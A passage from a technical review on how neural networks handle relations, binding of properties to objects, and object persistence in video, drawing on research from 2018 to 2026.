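A theorem appears to rule out this kind of success. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) proved that perceptrons trained in the usual way cannot recognize sameness between symbols they did not see in training, however many examples they receive.

The theorem assumes *one-hot* inputs, in which each symbol has its own unit at every position. Suppose a perceptron must answer +1 for two matching symbols and −1 for two different ones, and that D and E never appear in training, so the weights from their units receive no training signal. Swapping the connections of the D and E units at the second position only would not change any step of training, but it would turn the input DD into DE. Since the starting weights are random, the network's answers to DD and DE must be equal on average over many training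 runs. The combined error is lowest when that average is 0, and even then the average squared error is at least 1 on each input.

By the universal approximation theorem, weights that solve the problem exist, but training does not find them. Sameness therefore needs further structure for this input format, in principle as well as in practice.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also proved that transformers can succeed on such tasks if the answer is a label such as "same". Their proof concerns a very wide transformer with one layer of attention, in which only the final weights are trained. This transformer succeeds because attention can use the dot products between the tokens at different positions, which form the same matrix for DD as for AA. A relational bottleneck passes on the same information.

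One part of their limit on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, and the other to the square root of the diversity of the symbols. If a single variable can take 10,000 equally likely symbols instead of 100, the second part becomes ten times smaller. The theory is thus consistent with Li and Webb's conclusion that varied symbols matter.

Transformers can still fail when the answer is a new symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues analysed the simplest such task, repeating the input, and showed that for models with very large token vectors, early training does not improve performance on unseen symbols. Adding one trainable number per attention head corrects this by making it easy to pass a token on unchanged. A second number makes it easier to compare tokens directly, and it reduced the data needed for some tasks by about a factor of ten. Adding both to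 GPT-2 required only 288 extra weights and lowered its perplexity on a small collection of Wikipedia articles from 64.0 to 60.5. So a small built-in bias towards comparison was useful even in an architecture that can learn to compare without it.

Li and Webb's experiment does not conflict with the theorem, for two reasons. First, their test tokens had almost certainly appeared in training. They drew the tokens for every prompt from one vocabulary and do not mention holding any back from training. With 10,000 tokens and 5 million training prompts, each token would appear in about 2,000 prompts. In the second task they set aside half the names, but only when calculating the averages for the edit.

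One of their conditions did contain unseen tokens, apparently by accident. Two hundred training prompts with four tokens each can contain at most 800 of the 10,000 tokens, so nearly every test prompt must have included a token the network had not seen. Even the transformer failed to generalize in that condition. Too few examples could also explain the failure, but the effect of more prompts is partly due to the network seeing more of the tokens.

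The second reason is that their perceptron looked up each token in a table of learned vectors, called an embedding, instead of receiving one-hot inputs. It used the same table at every position. Tong and Pehlevan had pointed out that the theorem does not apply when the table is shared. Swapping the entries for D and E then changes both positions at once. This turns DD into EE, which has the same answer, and can never turn it into DE.

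They confirmed this with test symbols that really were absent from training. They trained a perceptron with a shared table on same-or-different pairs made from half of a set of symbols, then tested it on pairs made from the other half. It did clearly better than chance once the full set had more than about 512 symbols, and was nearly perfect beyond about 4,096. The unseen symbols still had their initial random vectors, each made of 256 numbers. Random vectors with that many numbers are almost all about equally far apart, so a new symbol would not have been close to any familiar one. The perceptron must have learned to compare the two vectors.

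Marcus's argument therefore holds for networks with separate input units for each symbol at each position, and a shared table is enough to overcome it. But such a table is itself a weak relational constraint, because it treats the input as a list of separate items and applies one function to each, as Deep Sets does. Every network Li and Webb trained had this table, including the plain perceptron. Their experiments show that attention is unnecessary for these tasks, but not that a network can manage without any built-in relational structure.

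The perceptrons also needed many training examples. Tong and Pehlevan trained theirs on 1.28 million pairs, whereas a network with a relational bottleneck could learn simple patterns from a handful of examples. Tartaglini and colleagues cite evidence that infants under a year old need fewer than ten examples to generalize "same" and "different". But the infants had already spent months looking at objects, just as Marcus's subjects had heard months of speech before the first "ga ti ga". A pretrained network might be a fairer comparison, but the CLIP transformers were still trained on a further 6,400 pictures.

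## Attribution: which object has which property

A network that can tell whether two items match may still mix up their properties. "Alice is tall and Bob is friendly" contains the same words as "Alice is friendly and Bob is tall", so a list of people and properties doesn't show who is tall. The network's weights don't contain the answer either, because they stay the same across prompts, while Alice may be tall in one prompt and short in another. Something in the activations for that prompt has to link Alice to "tall".

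### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that large language models make this link by adding tags called binding IDs. The model adds one vector to its representation of Alice and a matching vector to its representation of "tall". Bob and "friendly" get a different matching pair. The tags do not depend on who the people are or what their properties are.

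In a simplified version, each tag has two numbers:

| Word | Tag | Tag after swapping the properties' tags |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| tall | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Bob | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| friendly | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

To answer a question about Alice, the model compares her tag with the tags of the two properties. The dot product is 1 for "tall" and 0 for "friendly", so the answer is "tall". After the property tags are swapped, "friendly" has the matching tag and the answer changes, although Alice is still tall in the prompt. Swapping the tags of Alice and Bob as well restores the original answer.

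Addition caused the binding problem when it merged a whole scene into one vector. Here the model adds the tag to each word's vector separately, so each word still has its own vector and the problem doesn't arise.

In the experiments, the prompt placed one person in the capital of France and another in the capital of Thailand, then asked for one person's city. If f(a) is the code for a country and b(k) is the tag for pair number k, the model's activation for that country should be f(a) + b(k). The tags can't be observed directly, but subtracting the first country's average activation over 500 samples from the second's cancels the country codes and leaves b(1) − b(0). Adding this difference to France's activation gives f(France) + b(1), so France now has the second tag. Subtracting it from Thailand's activation gives Thailand the first tag. People's tags can be swapped in the same way.

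The table shows how often LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, still gave the answer that the original prompt supports.

| Tags swapped | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

Accuracy near zero means that the edit swapped the two people's countries, so the model must be using the tags. If the edit had only destroyed the information, accuracy would be near 50 per cent, because there are two possible answers.

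Tags also carried over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from other material. Tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for tags from the original task and 31 per cent for random vectors. Tags from a task with longer biographical descriptions gave only 47 per cent. In one question-answering task, the model attributed properties by a different mechanism, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. Li and Webb found the same response to swapped tags in a perceptron, so tags do not require a transformer.

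### Position, word and pointer

A tag plausibly contains the pair's number (first, second and so on). Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found a part of the activations that mainly encodes this order, and showed that editing it changes which property the model gives to which entity. This is consistent with another result from Feng and Steinhardt, who changed the position codes of the names and countries and saw almost no effect. They changed the codes after the model had computed the activations, when the order was already part of the tag.

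Most of this evidence came from lists of two or three pairs, with some up to seven. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of 20 and found that order alone could not explain the answers. They distinguish three mechanisms, which can be illustrated with a list of people and what they love:

- The *positional* mechanism works out which group the question is about, such as the second, and retrieves the answer from that group.
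- The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question. Asked what Ann loves, it looks for the group that contains "Ann" and retrieves the item that goes with her.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself, which an earlier step has already found.

The third mechanism is useful because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the mask lets information pass from "Tim" to "tea" but not back, since "tea" comes later. To answer who loves tea, the model can find "tea", pick up a pointer to "Tim" there, and follow it. It cannot search for a name marked with "tea", because "Tim" never received that information.

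All three mechanisms normally give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two prompts and copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first, just before the model retrieved its answer.

| Group | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
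| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The copied activation comes from a question about Ann, who is in the second group of the second prompt and loves pie. If the activation contains a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second group of the first prompt. If it contains the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the copy has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

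With 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, which suggests that the model's positional information was imprecise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensated for this. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when it was the first.

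To test whether the copied activation held a pointer to "pie" or the answer "pie" itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, a word absent from the first prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation from the usual layer, but it did when they copied it from the next layer. The activation at the usual layer must therefore have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first prompt.

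They then described the answers with a formula that gives group i the score

w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r].

Here p, l and r are the groups that the three mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on p, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The curve is wider in the middle of the list, so the positional term favours several neighbouring groups there. The other two terms each pick out a single group. In an ordinary prompt, p, l and r are the same group, so these two terms raise the right group above its neighbours.

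The formula scored about 0.95 against the answers of a small Gemma model, where 1 means identical predictions. A version in which position picks out exactly one group scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. Much of that low score comes from assuming that position is exact. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, so imprecise position information explains much of the model's behavior even without the other mechanisms.

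The study tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion weights, on ten tasks. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten. Filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and made positional information even less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why language models often overlook facts in the middle of long texts.

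An object's properties can also change during a text. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, traced such updates in Gemma and Llama models to a small group of attention heads. These heads pass on the new binding and use it when a question mentions the entity. The Gemma models carried this information in both queries and keys, while the Llama models carried it mainly in keys, so model families can learn somewhat different versions of the same solution.

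### Binding errors in images

A vision-language model usually consists of a vision transformer, which turns an image into patch vectors, and a language model, which receives those vectors along with the words of the prompt. In 2024, Campbell and colleagues looked for binding errors in such models using four kinds of test, including the search for a green L among red Ls and green Ts.

In the counting test, GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were accurate up to about five objects and much less accurate from six upwards. People have a similar limit when they must judge a number at a glance. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape and worst when all the objects were alike, so the number of objects was not the only difficulty.

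In the third test, the models had to list the objects in a scene. Campbell and colleagues measured the risk of confusion by counting *feature triplets*, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes with more triplets, and so did image generators when drawing a scene from a description.

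The analogy test gave much weaker evidence. The models saw a pair of shapes, for example with the same shape but different colours, and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations. Claude was always right and GPT-4o scored 99 per cent. GPT-4V improved from 91 to 99 per cent when each pair had its own image, which makes confusion less likely. But Gemini scored only 56 per cent with one image and 60 with separate ones, even though it listed the features of every object perfectly. Its difficulty must have been mainly with the analogy rather than with binding.

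Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, searched the internal representations of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, for the reused feature codes that Campbell and colleagues had blamed for such errors. The model's codes for single coloured letters were more alike when the letters shared a colour or a shape. This pattern of similarity correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from reused codes, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if each combination had its own code. When the model searched a crowded image, the attention that missed the target also fell mostly on objects that shared a feature with it.

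The vision transformer may still contain the right information. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave DINOv2 images that each contained six colours, six shapes and 18 of the 36 possible combinations. They trained probes to identify which combinations were present and measured how much of the uncertainty each probe removed. The best probe on the *summary token*, a single vector for the whole image, removed 48.5 per cent. A probe on the full set of patch vectors removed 92.2 per cent. Dey and colleagues found a similar loss of detail when slots condensed DINOv2's patches. But the probes show only that the information is available, not that a language model connected to DINOv2 would use it.

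### Places as identifiers

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how a language model retrieves the properties of objects in an image. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of coloured shapes in a grid, each with a caption that described all the objects but one, and had it describe the remaining one. One group of attention heads computed that object's position, and a group in later layers used the position to retrieve its colour and shape. Position acts as a binding identifier because it distinguishes an object from the others whatever its features are.

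The researchers tested this by swapping codes, as in the experiments with Alice and Bob. They calculated the average difference between the keys of patches at two places and used it to exchange the places' codes. When they then asked for the colour of one shape, the model gave the other shape's colour 93 to 99 per cent of the time.

These place codes were weaker when objects shared features, which is also when the models made more binding errors. To test whether the weak codes caused the errors, Assouel and colleagues replaced the activation at the last token with the average activation from images whose objects had distinct features and whose missing object was in the same place. The table shows how often the model then described the missing object correctly.

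| Grid | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, activation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 by 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half the loss in both grids. This is good evidence that the model can use a clear place code, but weaker evidence about the source of the errors, because the replacement also gives the model the missing object's location, and working that out is part of the task. The study covers one model, and Assouel and colleagues don't know why shared features weaken the codes.

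Identifiers can also connect an image to a text. In *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025) gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B an image of a green sphere and a red cube, with a text that said which lettered item the green object contained and which the red object contained. They then asked the model what the sphere contained, which required it to connect the sphere in the image to "green" and the item in the text. Swapping the identifiers of the two objects' image patches reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to between 0 and 5 per cent, and swapping the items' identifiers did the same. Swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 95 per cent. So an image patch and a word can have matching identifiers.

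### Lines and pointing

People avoid binding errors by looking at objects one at a time. Two remedies encourage a vision-language model to do something similar without changing its architecture. One changes the image and the other changes what the model writes before it answers.

In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four rows, and told the model to scan them in order. The search scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine accuracy on images with and without the target, so a model that always answers "absent" gets 0.

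| Test | Model | Original image | With lines and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, flat shapes | GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Search, flat shapes | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Counting, flat shapes | GPT-4o | 12.0% | 38.8% |
| Counting, flat shapes | Qwen2.5-VL | 5.8% | 40.8% |
| Counting, photographs | GPT-4o | 29.8% | 35.7% |
| Counting, photographs | Qwen2.5-VL | 18.9% | 17.3% |

Adding lines to the image helped GPT-4o more than asking it to think step by step without them. But the gains on photographs were small, and Llama 4 became worse at describing scenes. In another test with GPT-4o, lines without row numbers raised counting accuracy only from 16.9 to 19.1 per cent, while numbered rows raised it to 31.6 per cent. For search, lines without numbers gave nearly all the benefit.

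The counting result for Qwen2.5-VL looks less impressive when broken down by the number of objects. With lines, it was right for 45, 59 and 77 per cent of the images with 12, 16 and 20 objects, but for only 13 and 10 per cent of those with 14 and 18. Better counting should not make 20 objects easier than 14. The model may often have answered as if the four rows held equal numbers, since 12, 16 and 20 are all multiples of four. GPT-4o's accuracy declined more steadily, from 65 per cent with ten objects to 26 per cent with 20, which looks more like real counting.

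The other remedy is to train a model to point, that is, to write each object's coordinates before answering. Haputhanthri and colleagues examined Molmo-7B, an open model trained this way. As it wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention concentrated on the object at that location, although the training had not directly rewarded any attention pattern. The coordinates depended on a few attention heads in one layer. When the researchers replaced the attention for one object with the attention for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between.

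They then trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL either to answer directly or to point before answering. For the search task, they used 2,000 scenes of 50 letters, each with at most one target. Both versions learned the task almost perfectly, but only the pointing version stayed accurate when a scene contained several targets. More targets should make the search easier, so the direct version must have learned some regularity of the training scenes instead of how to search.

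For counting, the models trained on images with up to ten objects and were tested on images with 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to zero, while the pointing version still did well. Its written format explains part of this advantage. Each point has a number, so after pointing to the thirteenth and last object, the model has already written "13" and only has to repeat it. But a version that wrote the numbers and descriptions with dots in place of coordinates did worse, so the coordinates helped too. Writing the coordinates before each object's description also worked better than writing them after it.

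These gains required training examples that included the right points for each task, which Haputhanthri and colleagues consider impractical for a general-purpose model. On photographs, both versions struggled even with familiar numbers of objects, although the version that pointed still transferred better to larger numbers.

### The strongest models

The models that made these errors date from 2023 to 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. There is evidence of progress for text. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes two sets of directions in a language model's activations, one for the traits of the entity the text is currently describing and one for the traits of the previous entity. The paper calls these sets slots, though the model learned them and they were not built into its architecture. In the models tested, the slot for the previous entity had only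 limited uses.

This may be why several large models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, struggled with a task that probably requires one token to hold several bindings. Newer frontier models could do the task. *Slot Machines* suggests that they either make better use of the previous entity's slot or solve the task another way, but does not establish which.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also make a general inability to attribute properties to objects very unlikely, since the games require a player to remember what each object is like and what it does. However, the grids give the model exact colour values. The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no published scores on the search, counting and description tests of Campbell and colleagues, so it is not known whether they still confuse the features of similar objects in a crowded picture.

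### What the identifiers mean for the 2018 argument

Battaglia and colleagues argued in 2018 that recombination requires computations that keep entities distinct and apply the same rules to all of them. Binding identifiers meet both requirements, because Alice and Bob have different tags and the same matching procedure works for people, countries and coloured shapes. On this point, the evidence from language models supports their argument.

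The identifiers are evidence against its conclusion about architecture. Two separate families of language models learned them from training on ordinary text, so a network can learn such computations without built-in entities, at least for short texts.

The experiments found identifiers in networks that already answered correctly, so they don't establish that every network needs them. Direct binding is one alternative, and the lexical mechanism can find Ann's drink from her name without information about which group she is in. A better test would compare networks that have identifiers with equally accurate networks that lack them, on combinations new to both.

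The transformer's architecture also helps with attribution. A tag is useful only if the thing it marks has its own vector, and the transformer provides one for every token. In an image, the model first has to group the patches that belong to an object, which may be one reason attribution has been harder in images than in text.

Built-in entities would still be more reliable in some cases. A graph network with a node for each person can store Ann's drink in Ann's node, where it is as easy to find among 20 people as among two. A language model tracks positions less precisely as the list grows, and needs other mechanisms to compensate. But someone has to supply the graph network's nodes, whereas the language model starts from plain text. Pointing is a compromise in which the model writes its own list of objects, so the explicit structure is in its written reasoning rather than its architecture.

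Learning identifiers also takes data and computation. Feng and Steinhardt found identifiers only in the larger models of each family, and swapping them worked more reliably as model size increased. Li and Webb's small networks learned theirs from a single artificial task, so a large model is not always necessary. Nobody has yet measured how much less data or computation a network would need for ordinary language if a designer supplied the identifiers from the start.

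## Persistence: the same object through time

The tags that link Alice to "tall" belong to a single prompt, in which every word stays where it is. In a video, objects move, turn and disappear behind one another, so a network also has to work out whether an object in the current frame is the same one that appeared earlier. The object's features are often not enough to determine this.

Suppose two identical balls roll towards each other behind a screen 4 metres wide. Ball A enters at the left edge at 2 metres per second, and at the same moment ball B enters at the right edge at 1 metre per second. After two seconds a ball comes out on the right at 2 metres per second, and after four seconds another comes out on the left at 1 metre per second. If the balls ran in separate lanes, the one on the right is A. But if they shared a lane, they collided, and balls of equal mass that collide head-on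 without losing energy swap velocities. The ball on the right is then B, and (ignoring the width of the balls) it comes out at the same time and speed as A would have. Telling which ball is which therefore requires knowing their full paths, including the part behind the screen.

In 1992 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that people track objects with *object files*. Each file is a temporary record that is tied to one object by its continuous path and collects that object's features. In their experiments, letters appeared briefly inside shapes, the empty shapes moved, and then a letter came back. People named the letter faster if it returned in its original shape than in a different one. In a neural network, the equivalent would be a slot or graph node that follows one object through a video.

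### Violation of expectation

Infants cannot describe what they expect, so developmental psychologists show them events that break a physical rule and measure how long they look. In one *violation-of-expectation* test, a ball rolls behind a pillar and comes out from behind a second pillar without appearing in the gap. By two and a half months, infants look longer at this than at an ordinary rolling ball.

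To test a network, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time. The network predicts each part of a video from the earlier parts, and its "surprise" is the difference between the prediction and what comes next. It gets a pair of videos right if the impossible one produces the larger error, so chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

Violation-of-expectation tests mostly check whether a network expects a hidden object to still exist, move continuously and keep its shape. But if someone swaps two identical balls behind a screen, the video looks the same as it would without the swap, so we can't tell from prediction error whether the network followed the right ball.

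### PLATO and V-JEPA

In *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, Piloto, Weinstein, Battaglia and colleagues (2022) built PLATO, a network that represents a scene as separate objects. PLATO encodes each object in a frame as 16 numbers, stores the codes from earlier frames, and uses an interaction network to predict every object's next code. For comparison, they trained versions that encode the whole scene as a single vector. The larger version used as many numbers per frame as PLATO and had about four million more weights in the part that makes predictions.

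The networks trained on 300,000 computer-generated videos of objects rolling, falling and colliding, none of which showed the test events. Each impossible test video joined mismatched halves of possible videos, cut at a frame they shared. Every frame and every pair of neighbouring frames therefore also appeared in a possible video, and a network could not succeed by spotting a sudden jump.

| Rule broken | PLATO | One vector for the scene |
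|---|---|---|
| Objects move along continuous paths | 89% | 71% |
| Moving objects keep their direction unless something changes it | 73% | 69% |
| Hidden objects still exist | 68% | 51% |
| Solid objects do not pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Objects keep properties such as shape | 66% | 49% |

The gap is large on every rule except the one about direction, where the single-vector network's five training runs varied too much for a firm conclusion. But Piloto and colleagues gave PLATO the correct outline of every object in every frame and kept each object in the same place in its memory from one frame to the next, which already solved belonging and much of persistence. The outlines cannot be the whole explanation, since PLATO showed no effect before its predictor was trained. Still, the two networks differed in both the information they received and their architecture. In preliminary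 work, the gap was also considerably smaller when the training videos resembled the test videos.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a vision transformer from Meta that has no slots and was trained on ordinary video such as cooking tutorials. During training, part of each clip is hidden, and a predictor predicts the vectors that an encoder computes for that part. Because it predicts these vectors rather than pixels, it need not reproduce unpredictable detail. For the tests, Garrido and colleagues gave the network the first frames of a video and measured the distance between its predictions and the encoder's vectors for the frames that followed.

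V-JEPA was right on 98 per cent of pairs in the IntPhys test, 66 per cent in GRASP and 62 per cent in InfLevel. Untrained networks, a network that predicts pixels, and two large multimodal language models of the time were much closer to chance. A smaller V-JEPA reached 86 per cent on hidden objects in IntPhys, compared with 51 per cent for untrained networks, but it did not reliably beat them on solidity or collisions, which depend on how objects affect one another.

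Garrido and colleagues concluded that a network can acquire intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. Their result is evidence against the view that slots are necessary, but it does not contradict PLATO's, because the two networks were tested differently and trained on very different data. Their network, V-JEPA, is also a transformer, so it has some relational structure built in.

The data requirements are also hard to compare. V-JEPA stayed above 70 per cent on IntPhys when trained on only 128 hours of distinct video, though it repeated that video until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years. PLATO averaged 75 per cent on its own tests after 50,000 videos, which Piloto and colleagues equate with 28 hours of experience. But they also equate the full 300,000 videos with 52 days, which would make 50,000 videos about 208 hours.

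### Harder tests

V-JEPA's score of 98 per cent on IntPhys is now hard to interpret as a measure of what such networks have learned. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* that splicing left a trace in the original videos, which a detector that does not represent objects can exploit. The best score on a rebuilt version was 70.8 per cent, though this does not prove that V-JEPA relied on the trace.

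Results also depend on the scoring rules. Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that worked best for each property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) fixed the number at two, and V-JEPA then scored 50.7 per cent on GRASP. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) lists a GRASP score of 73 per cent for the largest V-JEPA.

A successor test, *IntPhys 2* (2025), uses more realistic and complex scenes. Most models scored at chance, while people were nearly perfect. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports scores of 52 per cent for V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA, and 50 per cent for a V-JEPA trained on video from infants' point of view.

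Networks may contain more information than their prediction errors reveal, but probes have not established whether they do. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes on several kinds of video model scored between 55 and 68 per cent on IntPhys 2. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 41 per cent for V-JEPA 2 with a linear probe and 78 per cent with a probe that uses attention over time. The more powerful probe may be computing part of the answer itself.

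Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts for a hidden object. They removed from the input the strip of the picture that a ball was moving through and had the predictor fill it in. They then checked whether the prediction was closer to the encoder's vectors for a video where the ball was still there or for one where it had vanished. In the version they studied most, the prediction was closer to "still there" in 92 per cent of scenes at first, and in none 0.27 seconds later. Predictions for a stationary ball did better, with 41 per cent closer to "still there" on average. The predictor did keep a weak trace of the moving ball. When they also hid 90 per cent of the remaining picture, as in V-JEPA 2's own training, this version's prediction stayed closer to "still there" for 1.1 seconds.

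When a ball went into a box that then closed and moved away, a probe could read the box's contents from the encoder's vectors for it for the full 3.5 seconds tested, so the encoder did not cause the failure. After half a second, the same probe found the ball in only 2 per cent of the predictor's outputs.

Training the predictor for 3,000 steps on artificial scenes with containers raised its success with a ball in a moving box from at most 5 per cent to 100. So a network without slots can learn to track a contained object with little training, at least in scenes like those it trained on. The same training raised the IntPhys score from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent, but training without any containers raised it to 94.3, and training on scenes where nothing moved to 93.8. A better IntPhys score is therefore poor evidence that a network keeps track of hidden objects.

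Unlike violation-of-expectation tests, the shell game requires the player to say where a ball is after it goes under one of several identical cups and the cups change places. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (March 2026), every vision-language model tested scored close to chance. Gemini 3 Pro wrote out plausible sequences of swaps, some of which had never happened.

*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) reviews several remedies from later work. One is to train a model to write down the cup's path, which helps much as pointing helps with counting. Another is to call a separate tracking program. The paper's own method gives the model an internal state that it updates with each group of frames, which is closer to an object file.

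Forgetting does not seem to be the only obstacle. Villar-Corrales and colleagues trained a video model that predicted a scene 8.4 per cent more accurately if it had seen the same scene before a 48-second interruption. But the model performed at chance on tasks such as learning which sound accompanies each swap of three cups, then tracking the cups by sound alone. They suggest that the model struggles with binding rather than memory. In their simpler tests of matching sights to sounds, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.3 per cent, while people scored between 84 and 99.

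### Keeping a slot on its object

Slot Attention does not provide persistence by itself, although slots look like a natural way to build in object files. Its slots start from random vectors, so the slot that covers the red ball in one frame may cover the blue one in the next. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual solution, which is to start each frame's slots from those of the previous frame. A slot that already covers the red ball then has an advantage in competing for the ball's patches.

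When objects look identical, a slot that starts from its object's last position can match the wrong object. Suppose ball A is at position 4 and moves right by 3 in each frame, while ball B is at position 8 and moves left by 3. In the next frame, A is at 7 and B is at 5. If A's slot starts from position 4, it will match B, which is now closer. If the network first moves each slot forward by its object's velocity, A's slot starts from 7 and matches A.

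When an object is hidden, no patch belongs to it, but Slot Attention still gives its slot a weighted average of the patches where the slot has a small share of the attention. The network has to learn to ignore this average and keep the slot's old contents.

Other designs align the slots after producing them. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, produce slots in random order and then rearrange them to match the network's predictions as closely as possible. Their agent learned several object-rich tasks faster than agents that represent the scene as a whole. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Slot-JEPA*, keep the slots' contents fixed and predict only how the region each one covers will move. This makes the slots stable, but one slot may cover several objects, especially identical ones such as two matching balls.

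### Hiding an object's past

A network with a stable slot for every object may still learn very little about how objects affect each other. In most frames of most videos, an object carries on as before, so a predictor can do well by continuing each object's motion separately. *Causal-JEPA* changes the training task so that this no longer works:

1. A pretrained encoder, which stays fixed, turns each frame into slots.
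2. The method picks one or more objects and hides their slots in every past frame except the earliest.
3. A transformer predicts the hidden slots, along with all the slots in future frames.
4. The loss is the squared distance between predicted and actual slots.

For example, ball A is at position −1 in frame 1 and is then hidden. Ball B rests at position 5 until frame 4, when it rolls away. If A hit B after moving at constant speed, it covered 6 units in 3 frames, so it must have been at 1 in frame 2 and at 3 in frame 3. The network can infer these positions only from B's motion.

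The visible frame identifies the object. The transformer does not encode the order of the slots, so it could not tell two completely hidden objects apart. Nam and colleagues therefore build the placeholder for each hidden slot from the object's earliest slot.

They tested the method on CLEVRER, a set of artificial videos of colliding objects and questions about them. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if one object had been absent. The table gives the percentage of these questions answered correctly with each of two slot encoders. The network in the top row has the same architecture but was trained without hidden histories.

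| Objects hidden in training | VideoSAUR slots | SAVi slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.7% | 41.1% |
| 1 | 49.7% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 34.1% |

With VideoSAUR, hiding four objects raised the score by 21 points, and the score across all question types by 6.6 points. The slots were the same throughout, so having separate slots was not enough for the network to learn the interactions. The gain depends on how many objects are hidden, however. With SAVi, hiding two objects added 19 points, but hiding four gave a lower score than hiding none.

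Nam and colleagues also used the method for planning in Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The planner predicts the results of many possible action sequences and chooses the one that should end closest to the goal.

| Model | Input for each frame | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, patches | 196 vectors of 384 numbers | 91.3% |
| The same predictor with slots | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 60.7% |
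| Causal-JEPA's predictor, nothing hidden in the past | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 76.0% |
| Causal-JEPA, one object hidden | 6 vectors of 128 numbers | 88.7% |

The slot models receive 768 numbers per frame, about 1 per cent of the patch model's 75,264. Evaluating 50 attempts took Causal-JEPA 673 seconds, compared with 5,763 for the patch model. Replacing patches with slots initially lowered the success rate by 31 points, but changes to the predictor and its training recovered most of that loss.

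### Better slots or an explicit graph

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (August 2026), Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues offer a different explanation for the planning result. They noticed that the VideoSAUR slots often split objects or mixed them with the background, and they switched to SlotContrast, an encoder trained to keep slots consistent over time. With these slots, a model that hid no histories succeeded in 84.7 per cent of Push-T attempts, about the same as the 85.3 per cent they measured for the full Causal-JEPA method with VideoSAUR.

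Hiding histories helped the weaker VideoSAUR slots only when the model also received proprioception, the robot's readings of its own position. Without those readings, hiding histories made results worse for both encoders. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect that the model filled in hidden slots from the robot's sensors instead of learning how objects interact.

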